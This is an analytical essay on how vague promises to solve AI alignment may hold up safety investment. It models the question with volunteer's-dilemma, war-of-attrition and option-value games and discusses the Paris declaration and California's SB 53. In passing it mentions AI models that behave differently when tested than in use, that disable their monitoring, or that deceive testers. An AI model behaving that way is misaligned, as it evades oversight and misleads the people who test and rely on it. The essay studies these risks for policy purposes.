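# How vague promises to solve AI alignment later can hold up investment in safety now

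## What is being promised, and who would have to act on it

AI alignment is the work of making an AI system reliably pursue what its developers and users intend, including when no one is checking. Nobody yet knows how to do this for systems much more capable than people. Many people expect that somebody will work it out before it matters.

That expectation may slow the work it relies on. If people expect alignment to be solved anyway, but nobody has said who will solve it, by when or to what standard, each party has some reason to hold back money and time until another specifies what is needed. Researchers who studied nanotechnology called this kind of standoff a waiting game. The claim that AI companies and governments are in one is a contestable hypothesis, because competition, lobbying or scientific difficulty could produce the same low spending.

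In his 2025 essay *The Gentle Singularity*, Sam Altman, who runs OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, sketches a "best path forward" in two steps. The first is "Solve the alignment problem". The second is to make superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people, cheap and widely available. The first step has no owner, deadline or budget, and no way to tell when it is finished. It would be unfair to read a blog post as a project plan, but a legislator or an investor who took this one at face value would believe that alignment comes first without knowing what anyone has to do about it.

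### Alignment, and what counts as investing in it

Altman's example of misalignment is the social media feed, which is very good at keeping people scrolling but does so by overriding what they want in the long run. More generally, developers train systems on measurable targets that only partly match what they want. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a survey of the science by more than 100 experts, gives the example of a language model trained to predict the next word when the developer wants a helpful and accurate product. Developers add safety training afterwards, but it does not always carry over to unfamiliar inputs, and models can behave differently in training and in use, which is why the definition includes the words "where no one is checking".

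The main worry is future AI systems. In *Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem*, evhub (2025), a researcher at the AI company Anthropic, called most current language models "pretty well aligned" but remained very worried about future ones. "Alignment" can also mean more than one thing. Altman describes it as a robust guarantee that AI systems act towards what "we collectively really want" over the long term, which is much harder to achieve than a system that does what its developers and users intend. A company could build the second kind of system and announce success without having kept the broader promise.

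A frontier developer is a company that builds the most capable AI models, such as OpenAI, Anthropic or Google. California law defines the term as an entity that has "trained or initiated the training" of a model with computing power above a high threshold, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *California’s SB 53*.

Safety investment means using money, staff or computing power to make AI systems safe, or delaying a release for that purpose. Delay is the easiest to overlook because it doesn't appear in budgets. A company that holds back a finished model for two months of extra testing loses sales, perhaps worth more than it pays its whole safety team. Similarly, chips running a safety experiment cannot train the next product at the same time.

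### A promise and a requirement

A diffuse promise is an assurance that a problem will be solved, with no named party, date, budget or test of success. A concrete requirement places a stated duty on a named party, sets a date and a test that the party can fail, and identifies who will pay. In law, whoever bears the duty usually pays for compliance.

The *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (2026), published in full by Government.nl, shows the difference. A group of heads of government and AI companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft, signed it on 9 November 2026. In its first commitment, "policy makers, researchers and developers" promise to establish a common framework for evaluating frontier models and managing their risks. Below, that commitment is on the left, and one way of turning it into a requirement, with invented details, is on the right.

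| | As signed in Paris | Rewritten as a requirement |
|---|---|---|
| Who acts | Policy makers, researchers and developers, jointly | OpenAI, for its own models |
| By when | No date | From 1 July 2027, at least 60 days before each release |
| Who pays | No budget | OpenAI pays the outside evaluator and supplies the computing power |
| What counts as failure | Nothing stated | The model disables its monitoring in more than 1 of 1,000 trials; OpenAI may not release a model that fails |

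OpenAI's finance department could put a price on the right-hand column but not on the left. Even so, the right-hand column might well be a bad rule. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* says models now more often distinguish test settings from real use, so a model could pass all thousand trials and misbehave afterwards. A careful drafter might prefer the vague version until there is a better test, and in that case the promise is vague because the science is unsolved.

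Parts of the rest of the Paris text are more specific. Developers commit to mechanisms for shutting down models within their control, including during training, and to comply with safety standards "established or recognized by competent national authorities". What a company must do under that second commitment therefore depends on which standards governments have adopted. The common framework is to rest on evaluation tools and methods that keep pace with the models, and researchers would have to supply many of these. Stanciuc (2026), in *AI firms sign Macron’s Paris Call*, noted that there are no shared risk limits and that the US, China, Google and Meta are not among the signatories.

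Some AI requirements are already concrete. California's SB 53 took effect on 1 January 2026. According to the law firm Goodwin (2025), its main duties require the most advanced developers to publish safety frameworks and transparency reports, share their assessments of catastrophic risk and report critical safety incidents. A large frontier developer must "write, implement, and clearly and conspicuously publish" its framework, according to the bill digest on CalMatters. The law specifies who must act and from what date, and a company can break it by publishing nothing or by ignoring what it published. But these duties mostly concern paperwork and procedure, so a company could comply in full while selling a model that nobody has shown to be aligned.

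### Three groups, each with a reason to wait

Companies could spend money on safety, governments could require them to, and researchers could say what a test should measure. These groups overlap, and Paul Christiano has belonged to all three. He once led alignment work at OpenAI, and *Personal statement on joining the OpenAI board* (Christiano, 2026) explains his return to the company. In between, he headed AI safety at the US government's AI Safety Institute and ran the Alignment Research Center, a research organisation.

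A company waits partly for commercial reasons. If it delays a release for more testing, it may lose customers to a less careful rival. It also has to guess what later rules will require, and if it guesses wrong, the money it spent on a safety system is wasted. So it looks to governments to set rules. *Sam Altman says the 'AI Singularity' Is near* (Sanders, 2026) reports that Altman said in a podcast released on 6 December 2026 that "we are going to need limits about how fast and how far" AI systems may go in improving themselves. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, had made a similar argument in September. *An Alien Mind* (Mowshowitz, 2026) paraphrases him as saying that OpenAI will hold back further scaling on its own as needed, but that it cannot manage the problem alone and that enforcing formal safety bars takes wider intervention, including international coordination.

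A company that makes such statements may be waiting, or it may be trying to end the wait by asking for the binding rule that is missing. Which reading is right depends on what the company does in the meantime and whether it supports a specific bill when one is proposed.

Governments face what the *International AI Safety Report 2026* calls the "evidence dilemma". If they act early, they may entrench an ineffective or harmful rule, but if they wait for conclusive evidence, they may leave the public unprotected. Major legislation takes years, while models improve month to month. Some existing rules apply above a threshold of computing power used in training, but companies have since found ways to improve a model by using more computing power when it runs. Because thresholds can become outdated this quickly, legislators have a decent argument for asking scientists before they act.

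The scientists cannot easily do what is asked of them. Methods for testing what AI models can do and how they tend to behave are immature. Companies have internal systems more capable than anything outsiders can study, and training a comparable model costs hundreds of millions of dollars, a cost that has grown about 3.5-fold a year since 2020. Outside researchers therefore depend on companies for access. They also depend on governments, because experiments cannot settle how much risk is acceptable. The 2026 report found no established mechanism for checking developers' own decisions to accept a risk before release.

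The company can wait for a rule, the legislator for evidence from researchers, and the researcher for access that the company controls. Each can have a good reason to wait without being lazy or dishonest. But this does not prove that anyone is waiting, and some companies have acted. Twelve published or updated frameworks for managing the risks of frontier AI in 2025, mostly without a legal duty to do so.

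### Paying for what others can use

Economists call something a public good when one person's use doesn't reduce what is left for others and nobody can be excluded from using it. A stable climate is the standard example. In *Examining AI Safety as a Global Public Good*, Blomquist, Siegel and colleagues (2025) apply the idea to AI. Everyone benefits from safety, but the company that takes the precautions bears their cost, so each company or country is tempted to let others pay. *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development* made the related point in 2019 that companies tend to spend too little on preventing safety failures because they don't bear the full cost of harm to people who never bought the product.

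Safety knowledge is only partly a public good. Any rival can copy a published method for catching deceptive behaviour in a model, but an unpublished method belongs to the company that found it and is closer to what economists call a club good. Some of the benefit is private anyway, since customers will pay for a model that does not embarrass them. Blomquist and colleagues point out that safety and capability work overlap, so a company that shares a safety advance may also give away some capability. The sharing problem looks worst for early, exploratory research. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (2025) argues that such research has large upfront costs and benefits that spill over to others, and that "we should strongly suspect" an undersupply.

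*Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment* (Tsoy, 2026) models one AI provider selling access to several competing firms, such as travel agencies that run customer chatbots. The provider first decides how much safety training to do, then bargains with each agency over the fee. The agencies may then do further safety training of their own and compete for customers. The provider's training improves every agency's chatbot, but the provider pays for all of it while the agencies keep part of the gain through bargaining. It may therefore train less than would be best for the industry or for the market as a whole. The agencies generally invest more than would maximise the industry's joint profit, because lower accident costs help each of them against its competitors. In Tsoy's model, a legal minimum level of safety raises investment but somewhat reduces profits, and a strict minimum might drive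 the provider out of the market.

Tsoy restricts the model to lower-impact errors, such as toxic replies or unqualified advice, and leaves out catastrophic risks, so it offers little evidence about loss of control over very capable systems. The provider in the model may underinvest in safety even though nobody promises anything, so low safety spending alone is poor evidence that promises are to blame. For the waiting hypothesis to hold, promises would have to reduce spending further than ordinary economic incentives already do.

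### Racing and waiting at the same time

An AI company can race to build capability while putting off investment in safety. Developers have announced hundreds of billions of dollars of investment in data centres, but that money mostly buys capability. The racing and the waiting can even reinforce each other, because the faster rivals move, the further a company falls behind if it spends an extra month on testing.

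A waiting game is still a different problem from a race. Companies in a race compete on speed, and getting one to slow down takes some assurance that the others will too. In a waiting game, the issue is who goes first in paying for safety or defining it. A clear requirement might end the waiting without slowing anyone much, because companies could race to meet it. Even a developer with no competitors might leave alignment for later because everyone around it assumed the problem would be solved. Safety and capability work also overlap, which makes safety investment harder to measure. Reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which people's ratings of a model's answers steer its further training, makes a chatbot less toxic and also makes it a better product. Whether to count that as safety investment can change the totals considerably.

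### The four links

For vague promises to be holding up safety investment, four things have to be true together.

1. The people who could act believe the promise.
2. Believing it lowers what they think they would gain by acting themselves.
3. They do less than they otherwise would have done.
4. No one else makes up the difference.

The first link looks weak for insiders, who do not seem to believe the promise. Christiano wrote in September 2026 that the AI industry, OpenAI included, is not on track to reduce the risk of losing control of AI to an acceptable level. On the podcast, Altman described his confidence that full self-improvement would go well for people as "not super-high". A weaker belief, that the odds are good enough to carry on, might have the same effect. Patel (2026), in *Paul Christiano*, summarises Christiano's view of the present plan for alignment: no single current approach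 has better than even odds of letting people control superintelligence, and the hope is that AI systems will find the solution themselves while they are rapidly improving. Alternatively, the people who believe the promise may be legislators and investors, who hear the assurances without the doubts.

The second link could have the opposite effect, because a company convinced that alignment is solvable may see more value in spending a million dollars on it than a company that considers the problem hopeless does. The belief discourages action only if the company also expects the solution to arrive whether or not it contributes, or to be much cheaper to find later.

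The third link is the hardest to observe because it requires comparing actual safety spending with what would have been spent if nobody had made the promise. Spending can double and still be lower than it would have been, or fall for reasons unrelated to promises.

The fourth might need only one willing contributor. Blomquist and colleagues describe actors large enough to gain from providing a public good even if nobody else contributes. They have powerful states in mind, though a leading developer with a great deal to lose from an accident might also fit. Governments and charities can also fund research that companies neglect. Delay is harder for outsiders to provide, because only the company that has the model, or a government with power over that company, can hold back the model's release.

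## Why each party waits for another: two games with numbers

Suppose one contributor is enough. Five AI companies all want a reliable way to catch an AI system that deceives its testers. Any of them could develop the method for $10 million, and once it exists all five can use it. The method is worth $50 million to each company. Each would pay for it if it knew the other four wouldn't, but would much rather another company paid.

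Diekmann (1985), in *Volunteer's Dilemma*, modeled this kind of situation as a one-round game in which everyone decides at once. Each player's best choice depends on what the others do. Paying makes sense if nobody else pays, but wastes money if someone else does.

### How often nobody pays

Let b be the gain, c the cost and N the number of companies. A company that pays gets b − c whatever the others do. A company that holds back gets b if at least one other pays and nothing otherwise. Let q be the chance that any one company holds back. The other N − 1 companies all hold back with probability q^(N−1), so a company that holds back gets b × (1 − q^(N−1)) on average.

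If paying were worth more than that, everyone would pay, and if it were worth less, nobody would. Neither pattern is stable. The companies have no reason to change their behaviour only when the two options are worth the same, which requires

q^(N−1) = c/b

Economists call this the symmetric mixed equilibrium. It is "mixed" because each company chooses at random whether to hold back, and "symmetric" because they all hold back with the same probability. The probability that all N hold back is q^N, which equals (c/b)^(N/(N−1)). *Yes, I'll do it* (Kopányi-Peuker, 2018) derives the same result.

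In the example, c/b is 0.2. Each of the five companies pays about a third of the time, and there is a 13.4% chance that nobody pays. Each company comes out $40 million ahead on average, exactly what it would gain by paying for the method itself, so hoping that another company will pay brings no extra gain. The chance that nobody pays rises with the number of companies, from 4% with two to almost 20% with a hundred.

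### Adding a promise

What follows is an illustration, not a published result. Everyone now believes that, with probability p, a solution will arrive from outside at no cost to any of the five. A company's payment makes a difference only if that rescue fails to come, so the expected gain from acting falls from b to (1 − p)b. Putting the smaller gain into the formula gives these figures for the five companies:

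| Believed chance of rescue | Each company pays | Nobody pays | Overall failure if the belief is accurate |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 33% | 13.4% | 13.4% |
| 25% | 28% | 19.2% | 14.4% |
| 50% | 20% | 31.8% | 15.9% |
| 80% | never | 100% | 20% |
| 90% | never | 100% | 10% |

If the promise is empty, the third column gives the failure rate, which more than doubles when the parties believe there is a 50% chance of rescue. The last column gives the failure rate if the promise is accurate. Even then, with a 50% chance of rescue, the problem goes unsolved more often than if nobody had mentioned help. An accurate promise reduces failure only when the chance of rescue exceeds about 87%.

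The companies don't lose from an accurate promise. If they believe it has up to an 80% chance of being kept, they still average $40 million each, because their savings on costs offset their losses from extra failures. The loss falls on people outside the game, who need the method to exist and were never going to pay for it. If the promise is empty but the companies believe it has a 50% chance of being kept, their average gain drops to about $32 million.

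The calculation assumes that the companies are identical, decide once, cannot talk to each other and all believe the same p. It also assumes that one payment solves the whole problem, and it leaves out rivalry between the companies and uncertainty about future rules. The weakest assumption for AI is probably that the rescue comes from outside, since promises to solve alignment often come from the companies in the game.

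The result also depends on nobody knowing who will pay. If everyone expects one company to pay, that company will still do so despite a 50% chance of rescue, because its expected gain of $25 million exceeds the $10 million cost.

A credible warning can have the opposite effect of a promise. *Cooperation as a volunteer's dilemma and the strategy of conflict in public goods games* (2009) shows that raising the damage from failure makes it more likely that someone provides the public good. If a warning convinced the five companies that the method was worth $100 million to each of them, the chance that nobody paid would fall from 13.4% to 5.6%.

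### When waiting costs money every year

Real companies can change their minds next month. Economists model this with the war of attrition, a game played over time that *An N-person war of attrition* (2019) traces to John Maynard Smith's 1974 work in biology. In an example with two companies and the same $10 million method, each company loses $2 million a year, say through incidents and lost customers, until one of them develops the method. The first to give in pays the $10 million, and the losses stop for both. The example ignores discounting, so a dollar next year counts the same as a dollar today.

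A company that holds out loses d = $2 million a year, but it saves c = $10 million if its rival gives in first. If the rival gives in at a rate of h per year, waiting saves the company an expected h × c a year, so it is indifferent between waiting and giving in when h × c = d. Each company therefore gives in at a rate of d/c, or 0.2 a year. Together they end the wait at a rate of 0.4 a year, so the average delay is c/(2d), or 2.5 years. Waiting costs the two companies together $10 million on average, and one still has to spend $10 million on the method, so the total is twice what it would have been if either had acted at once.

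Now suppose both companies believe that an outside rescuer might arrive at any time, at a rate of 0.1 a year, or once a decade on average. Holding out becomes more attractive, because either the rival or the rescuer might save the company its $10 million. The condition becomes (h + 0.1) × c = d, and each company gives in at a rate of only 0.1 a year. The average delay doubles to five years if no rescuer exists, and still rises to 3.3 years if one does.

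If both companies believe the rescue rate is 0.2 a year or more, neither ever gives in. The wait is then shorter than the original one only if a real rescuer arrives, on average, in less than two and a half years.

A promise with a firm date can have a different effect. *Toilet Cleaning and Department Chairing* (Bilodeau and Slivinski, 1994) studies volunteers who benefit from a job only for a limited time, like a professor close to retirement who might chair a department. The same reasoning applies to a rescue date that everyone believes. Suppose a free solution will certainly arrive in eight years, and one company could develop the method now for $9 million and the other for $10 million. At $2 million a year, the company with the higher cost gains from paying only if more than five years remain, so it will never pay after year three. The company with the lower cost would still pay until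 halfway through year four.

So just after year three, the lower-cost company knows the other won't pay, and it pays immediately. Just before year three, the other company expects this and prefers to wait a few weeks. The same reasoning applies at each earlier date, back to today, so the lower-cost company pays at once. If the promised date were only four years away, neither company would pay at all.

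A vague promise gives people no date to reason backward from, but they may not reason backward even when there is one. When *Volunteering a Public Service* tested this kind of game in a laboratory, subjects did not treat the predicted solution as the obvious way to play. They seem to have been unable to predict what their opponents would do and to have played as well as they could on guesses.

### What people do in the laboratory

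Experiments on the single-round game show fairly clearly that large groups do better than the equations predict. Goeree, Holt and Smith (2017), in *An Experimental Examination of the Volunteer's Dilemma*, had people play in groups of 2 to 12 for 20 rounds. Individuals volunteered less often in larger groups, as the equilibrium predicts. But larger groups were less likely to have no volunteer, when the equilibrium predicts they should be more likely. *Fact-Finding in Social Networks* (2025) reports that experiments in the wider literature support the predicted fall in individual volunteering but typically not the predicted fall in group success.

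Goeree and colleagues attribute the difference to noise in people's choices. If each person has a 10% chance of volunteering on a whim or by mistake, a group of twelve will have no volunteer only 28% of the time, and a group of a hundred will almost always have one.

Kopányi-Peuker ran the test with much larger groups, using 648 subjects in Amsterdam and Valencia who each made one decision. If at least one person in a group volunteered, everyone in it received €10, and each volunteer paid either €5 or €8. Every group of 15 or more had at least one volunteer. In the group of 103 with the €5 cost, 21% volunteered, compared with fewer than 1% in equilibrium. About 22 people therefore each paid €5 when one volunteer would have been enough. There was only one group of 103 at each cost, and one group of 39, so the success rates for the largest groups are based on very few groups.

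Groups of three did worse, with a volunteer in 67% of them at a cost of €5 and in only 41% at €8. None of these subjects heard a promise of rescue, but the change in cost is a rough substitute because the equilibrium depends only on the ratio of cost to expected gain. Going from €5 to €8 raises that ratio as much as believing in a 37.5% chance of rescue would. The equilibrium success rates are 65% at €5 and 28% at €8, so the higher cost reduced success, but by less than predicted. In the larger groups, cost had no significant effect on volunteering.

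The number of companies at the frontier of AI is closer to three than to a hundred. Random behavior is also less likely to lead one of them to volunteer, because a company rarely spends $10 million on a whim, as a student may do with €5.

Some people want to be the one who acts. In *Let Me, or Let George?*, Bergstrom, Garratt and Leo (2017) gave a $10 bonus to all but one member of each group and let anyone give up $1 or $4 to help the unlucky one. Subjects had 30 seconds to volunteer and could tick a box to do so at the first possible instant. When helping cost $1 and was anonymous, an estimated 22% were "let-me-do-it" types, who prefer doing the good deed to having someone else do it. Announcing the donor's name raised that to 36%. When helping cost $4, the estimates were 15% with anonymity and 19% without. Bergstrom and colleagues think Wikipedia and Linux succeeded because of such people.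 An AI company whose founders care a great deal about safety might act in the same way, though such people were rarer in the experiment when helping cost more.

When people know the deadline, many wait until just before it to act. In *Gender Differences in Accepting and Receiving Requests for Tasks with Low Promotability*, Babcock, Recalde and colleagues studied a task that everyone prefers someone else to do. Each group of three had two minutes for one member to make an investment that benefited all of them. Kopányi-Peuker reports that about 84% of the groups managed it, roughly two thirds of them in the last moments. That success rate is reassuring only if the parties know when the deadline is.

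### Why a large group may not wait long

In the two-company calculation, each company knew the other's costs. *Dragon-slaying and ballroom dancing* (Bliss and Nalebuff, 1984) analyses a war of attrition in which each person knows only their own cost of doing the job. People with higher costs wait longer, so the person with the lowest cost gives in first. This is more hopeful than dice-rolling, because after the wait the job at least goes to the person best placed to do it.

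*Dynamic Collective Action and the Power of Large Numbers* (Battaglini and Palfrey, 2024) reaches a more hopeful result for large groups. In a similar game, people who lose little by volunteering do so early, and the rest hold out for longer. When one volunteer is enough, the inefficiency from delay shrinks as the group grows, and in the limit someone acts instantly, because a large group is likely to contain someone who loses very little by volunteering. A companion paper, *Welfare in the Volunteer's Dilemma* (Battaglini and Palfrey, 2024), shows that average welfare in the single-round game also rises with group size, even where the chance of success does not.

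In AI, this is a serious objection to the waiting hypothesis. Universities, charities and start-ups could all develop a method for detecting deception, and the more of them there are, the less it should matter that OpenAI or Google is holding back. The objection holds only if these newcomers can do the research, which for some experiments requires access to a frontier model.

The favorable result also fails to hold when many contributors have to act. Battaglini and Palfrey find that if success requires a fixed share of the group, however small, the project fails once the group is large enough. It can avoid this only if the required share shrinks faster than the cube root of 1/n as the group size n grows. Participation can also stall partway, because people who see few others joining grow pessimistic and give up. One laboratory can publish a detection method for everybody, but each developer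 has to run it on its own systems and hold back any that fail.

### Naming one party

If all five companies know that the job belongs to one of them, say Google, the other four hold back. Google then gets $40 million if it pays and nothing if it refuses, so it pays without anyone having to threaten it. Bilodeau and Slivinski prove that, for every participant, the waiting game has an equilibrium in which that participant acts immediately and the rest wait. Diekmann (1993) notes that groups usually cannot reach these one-volunteer solutions without coordination. The five companies lack an agreement on which of them should pay.

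An obvious difference between the parties can supply that agreement. Healy and Pate (2009), in *Asymmetry and Incomplete Information in an Experimental Volunteer's Dilemma*, used Goeree and colleagues' payoffs of $1.00 each if someone volunteers and $0.20 each if no one does, but volunteering cost some subjects $0.20 and others $0.60. In the mixed equilibrium for an unequal pair, the high-cost player volunteers 75% of the time and the low-cost player 25%, because each must volunteer just often enough to leave the other indifferent between volunteering and waiting. But when subjects knew both costs, the low-cost player volunteered about 92% of the time and the high-cost player about 16%. Subjects seem to have used the difference in cost to decide who should volunteer.

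Asking someone to help can have a large effect. In the summer of 1972, Thomas Moriarty staged thefts of a portable radio from an unattended blanket at Jones Beach, New York. According to ABC News' *Re-Creating the 'Beach Blanket Experiment'*, one in five bystanders intervened when the owner had not spoken to them, but 95% did when the owner had asked them to watch the things. In *Crime, Commitment, and the Responsive Bystander* (1975), Moriarty attributes the result to the commitment people had made to the victim. The request therefore did more than coordinate the bystanders, because ignoring the theft would have meant breaking their word to the owner. A company named in a communiqué has made no such commitment unless it agreed to the role.

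If the parties can't agree on who should do the job, a rule can decide. Goldlücke and Tröger, in *The multiple-volunteers principle*, propose asking everyone at once whether they volunteer. If enough people say yes, one of them gets the job. Otherwise it goes to someone who said no, which makes saying no risky. Farrell and Simcoe study standards committees, where companies hold out for their own proposal rather than to avoid a bill, and find that ending the contest early with a random choice is often efficient. Parties who meet repeatedly may not need a rule. Amir, Liu and colleagues, in *On the repeated volunteer's dilemma with equal cost sharing*, show that tacit cooperation is always possible in the repeated game when one volunteer is enough.

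### Where a name is not enough

In a prisoner's dilemma, naming someone to act achieves nothing without enforcement. Suppose two rival companies could each hold back a new model for two months of testing. Holding back costs a company $30 million in sales. It also makes a damaging accident less likely, which is worth $20 million to each company. If both hold back, each gains $10 million. If only one does, it loses $10 million and its rival gains $20 million.

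Each company does better by releasing, whatever the other does. Announcing that Google is responsible for going first doesn't change this, because Google is still $10 million better off releasing the model. A penalty of more than $10 million for any company that releases early would make both hold back. But in the detection example, Google would pay even without a penalty.

Group size also affects the two games differently. Martinez-Martinez and Normann ran prisoner's dilemma experiments with groups of different sizes and found that cooperation fell as players were added, which they attribute to greater uncertainty about what the others would do. In the volunteer's dilemma, a large group can succeed even if many people hold back, because it needs only one volunteer.

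The game AI companies are in depends on whether a safety measure is worth its price to the company that pays for it. If the detection method were worth only $8 million to each of the five companies, none would buy it alone for $10 million, even though it would be worth $40 million to them together. Coordination would no longer be enough, and someone would have to either force one company to pay or split the bill among them.

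A sufficiently convincing promise can have the same effect. If the method is worth $50 million to each company, and each believes there is an 85% chance of rescue, then paying for the method brings any one company an expected benefit of $7.5 million. The expected benefit to all five is still $37.5 million, but a company named to pay would now refuse to spend the $10 million unless someone could force it to.

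## How unknown future rules and pressure from rivals change the decision

In the games so far, every company knew what it would be buying. A company that has to guess what a later rule will require can gain by postponing an irreversible investment until it knows more. Economists call this gain option value.

Suppose a company can afford to build only one tool for monitoring AI systems, at a cost of $100 million. A regulator is equally likely to choose either of two standards. A tool that fits the chosen standard is worth $240 million, and one that doesn't is worth nothing.

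Building now costs $100 million and has a 50% chance of returning $240 million, for an average profit of $20 million. A simple comparison of costs and benefits therefore favors building, but waiting a year for the regulator's choice is more profitable. The company can then build the right tool and gain $140 million for certain, which is worth $127 million today at a 10% discount rate. Waiting is still slightly better if the regulator takes 20 years. A company that can afford two tools could cover both standards now, and waiting would then be better only if the regulator chose within 13 years.

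McDonald and Siegel (1982), in *The Value of Waiting to Invest*, give the example of a canal through the Everglades. A government can build the canal later, but it cannot restore the wetland once the canal is built. They found that, under ordinary assumptions, it can be best to wait until the benefits are double the cost. Pindyck (1990), in *Irreversibility, Uncertainty, and Investment*, gives the example of a factory that costs $800 and makes one widget a year. Widgets sell for $100 now and will sell for either $150 or $50 from next year. Building today is worth $300, so the firm would build if its only alternative were never to build, but waiting to see the price is worth $386.

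The same is true of the monitoring tool, so a government can delay investment in it by announcing that standards are coming without saying which. A company would have invested if it had expected no standard and thought the tool would be worth $120 million.

The company would build immediately if it were about 95% sure which standard the regulator will choose, or if converting the wrong tool into the right one cost less than $28 million. Adaptability probably matters more for AI, because much safety research carries over from one rule to another. A team that has learned to detect deception in a model keeps most of that knowledge if the regulator later asks for a different test. Option value is therefore a poor reason to postpone basic alignment research, though it is a good reason to postpone an expensive compliance system.

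A company can also spend a little to find out more. *Pilot Early, Commit Late* (2026), a model of how businesses adopt AI, treats a small pilot as a third choice besides investing fully and waiting. A pilot keeps the later decision open and, unlike waiting, builds some ability in the meantime.

### When the standard needs the tool first

The analysis so far assumes that the regulator chooses independently of the companies. But it is hard to require a test that nobody has shown to work, so the regulator may be waiting for a tool before it sets the standard that the companies are waiting for.

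Suppose the regulator will choose between two standards one year after either of two companies has built a tool, and could still choose either one. If one company builds and the other waits, the builder expects $20 million and the other expects $127 million. If neither builds, they face the same choice next year, so the delay could continue.

A company loses less than $2 million by putting off a $20 million gain for a year, and waiting gives it a chance at the much larger gain from letting the other company go first. In the equilibrium where both companies behave alike, each has only a one in 60 chance of building each year, so it takes about 30 years on average before either does. This is an illustration, not a forecast, and it leaves out any losses from accidents during the wait. Including those losses would shorten the wait.

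It also assumes that building first gives a company no influence over the rule. If the first tool had a 75% chance of becoming the standard, building it would be worth $80 million, and the average wait would fall to about four years. Companies that want to shape a rule therefore have a reason to invest early, but also a reason to fight over the rule.

### Companies that fight over the standard

*Choosing the Rules for Consensus Standardization* (Farrell and Simcoe, 2009) models a committee in which two companies each propose a standard. Both prefer either standard to none, but each earns more if its own is chosen, perhaps because it holds the patents or has a head start. Neither can pay the other to give way, so each holds out for the other to concede in a version of the war of attrition.

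Each company knows how good its own proposal is but not how good its rival's is. A company with a better proposal has more to gain from winning and holds out longer, so the better proposal wins. Holding out causes delay, which grows with the winner's advantage over the loser. If winning brought no advantage, the company with the worse proposal would give way immediately.

A neutral party that knows nothing about the proposals can improve on this by setting a deadline and tossing a coin if the companies are still deadlocked. The figures below show the average quality of the chosen standard, discounted for delay. They apply Farrell and Simcoe's formulas to proposals whose quality is equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 1. Choosing the better proposal at once would score 0.67.

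| | Winner earns twice as much as loser | Winner earns three times as much |
|---|---|---|
| Wait until one side gives way | 0.53 | 0.46 |
| Toss a coin at once | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| Toss a coin after the best deadline | 0.57 | 0.55 |

At a 10% discount rate, the best deadline is about 14 months in the first column and 10 months in the second. A regulator could therefore speed things up even if it couldn't judge the proposals. But the scores include only the companies' own gains, and a coin toss between two safety tests might leave the public with the worse one.

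Simcoe (2010), in *Standard Setting Committees*, measured this kind of delay at the Internet Engineering Task Force, which writes many of the standards that run the internet. The study compared proposed standards with documents that went through the same publication process but gave participants less to fight over because they would not become standards. Between 1993 and 2003, each extra percentage point of private-sector participation in a committee added 7.8 days. Participation rose by 30 points during the 1990s, which implies about eight extra months for a typical standard. This delay occurred even though the committees already had proposals to debate.

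### Fear of being overtaken

Waiting is worth less when a competitor might take the opportunity. In Pindyck's example, the firm should build its factory immediately if there is more than a 22% chance that a competitor will fill the market during the year. McDonald and Siegel get a similar result for an innovator whose product could suddenly become worthless if a rival launches a better one.

A company that waits to build a new AI model risks losing out to a rival, but waiting to build safety tools mostly doesn't carry that risk. If a rival builds a monitoring tool first, the company may be able to copy or buy it, and it also learns something about which standard will be adopted. This helps explain how a company can race to build models while delaying investment in safety.

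Tan (2026) argues in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* that even a large danger doesn't slow the rush to deploy AI if everyone shares the danger. In the paper's model, two players can each deploy artificial general intelligence, meaning AI that can do all the cognitive work people do. The first to deploy takes the whole prize, but if the system is misaligned, both suffer the same ruin.

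Suppose deployment costs 10, the system has a 90% chance of being safe, and ruin would cost each player 1,000. If one player deploys, the other expects to lose 100 from ruin whether it deploys or holds back, so the risk of ruin doesn't affect its choice. Each will therefore deploy if the prize is worth more than about 11. But the prize must be worth about 122 for a player to come out ahead after counting its own expected loss from ruin, and about 233 after counting both players' losses. Doubling the cost of ruin would roughly double these last two thresholds, but each player would still deploy for any prize above about 11.

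Confidence in one's own safety work makes the pressure to deploy first worse. A player that believes its own system has a 90% chance of being safe, and its rival's an 85% chance, would deploy even if the prize were worth nothing, to keep the rival from going first.

The argument depends on the rival deploying if you don't. Tan defends this assumption by saying that the race is already under way. Abraham, Kavner and Moon (2025), whom Tan discusses, instead consider players who can still choose whether to start racing. They find that cooperation can be stable when the risk outweighs the advantage of being first.

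Tan proposes two remedies. The first is to require any player that deploys to post collateral, which it forfeits if it deploys without independent safety certification. The full amount would be twice what one player would lose from global ruin. Tan concedes that nobody could pay this, though smaller sums would still help. The second is to share the prize with the loser, who would need about 48% of it in the example.

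### When two rivals can slow down together

In *Cooperating Against Catastrophe*, Fudenberg and Koh (2026) ask when profit-seeking firms would slow down without a government forcing them to. The 2026 appeals for pacing prompted the question. In their model, two firms watch each other and can change speed at any time.

Each firm chooses a speed between 0 (a pause) and 1 (a race at full speed), and its capability is the sum of its past progress. A safety threshold, which could stand for the state of alignment research, advances at a fixed rate g between 0 and 1. There is no risk as long as the more capable firm stays at or below the threshold. If it goes above, both firms face a chance of a disaster that would end their profits for good. In the main version of the model, this risk grows with the gap between the leading firm's capability and the threshold.

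A firm's profits rise at rate α with its own capability and fall at a smaller rate β with its rival's. If both race, their profits grow at α − β. If both pace, meaning they advance exactly as fast as safety does, their profits grow at only g(α − β), but they run no risk.

Because the risk changes during a race, Fudenberg and Koh convert it into an "effective hazard", the constant risk that would make racing from the threshold equally attractive. With a discount rate r and an effective hazard h, each firm's future is worth:

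- 1/(r − (α − β) + h) times its current profits if both race;
- 1/(r − g(α − β)) times its current profits if both pace.

Joint pacing is therefore better when h exceeds (1 − g)(α − β), the profit growth that the firms give up by pacing. But a firm that slows down alone gives up more, because its rival keeps growing, so h must exceed a higher cutoff, (1 − g)α, before racing breaks down.

Fudenberg and Koh give a numerical example in which g is one half. If the example is rescaled to a discount rate of 10% a year, profits grow by 3.3% a year when both firms race and 1.7% when both pace. The two cutoffs are 1.7% and 3.3% a year. The table shows what each firm's future is worth in years of current profits.

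| Effective hazard per year | Both race | Both pace | What can last |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 13.0 | 12.0 | Racing only |
| 3% | 10.3 | 12.0 | Either racing or pacing |
| 4% | 9.4 | 12.0 | Pacing, but not permanent racing |

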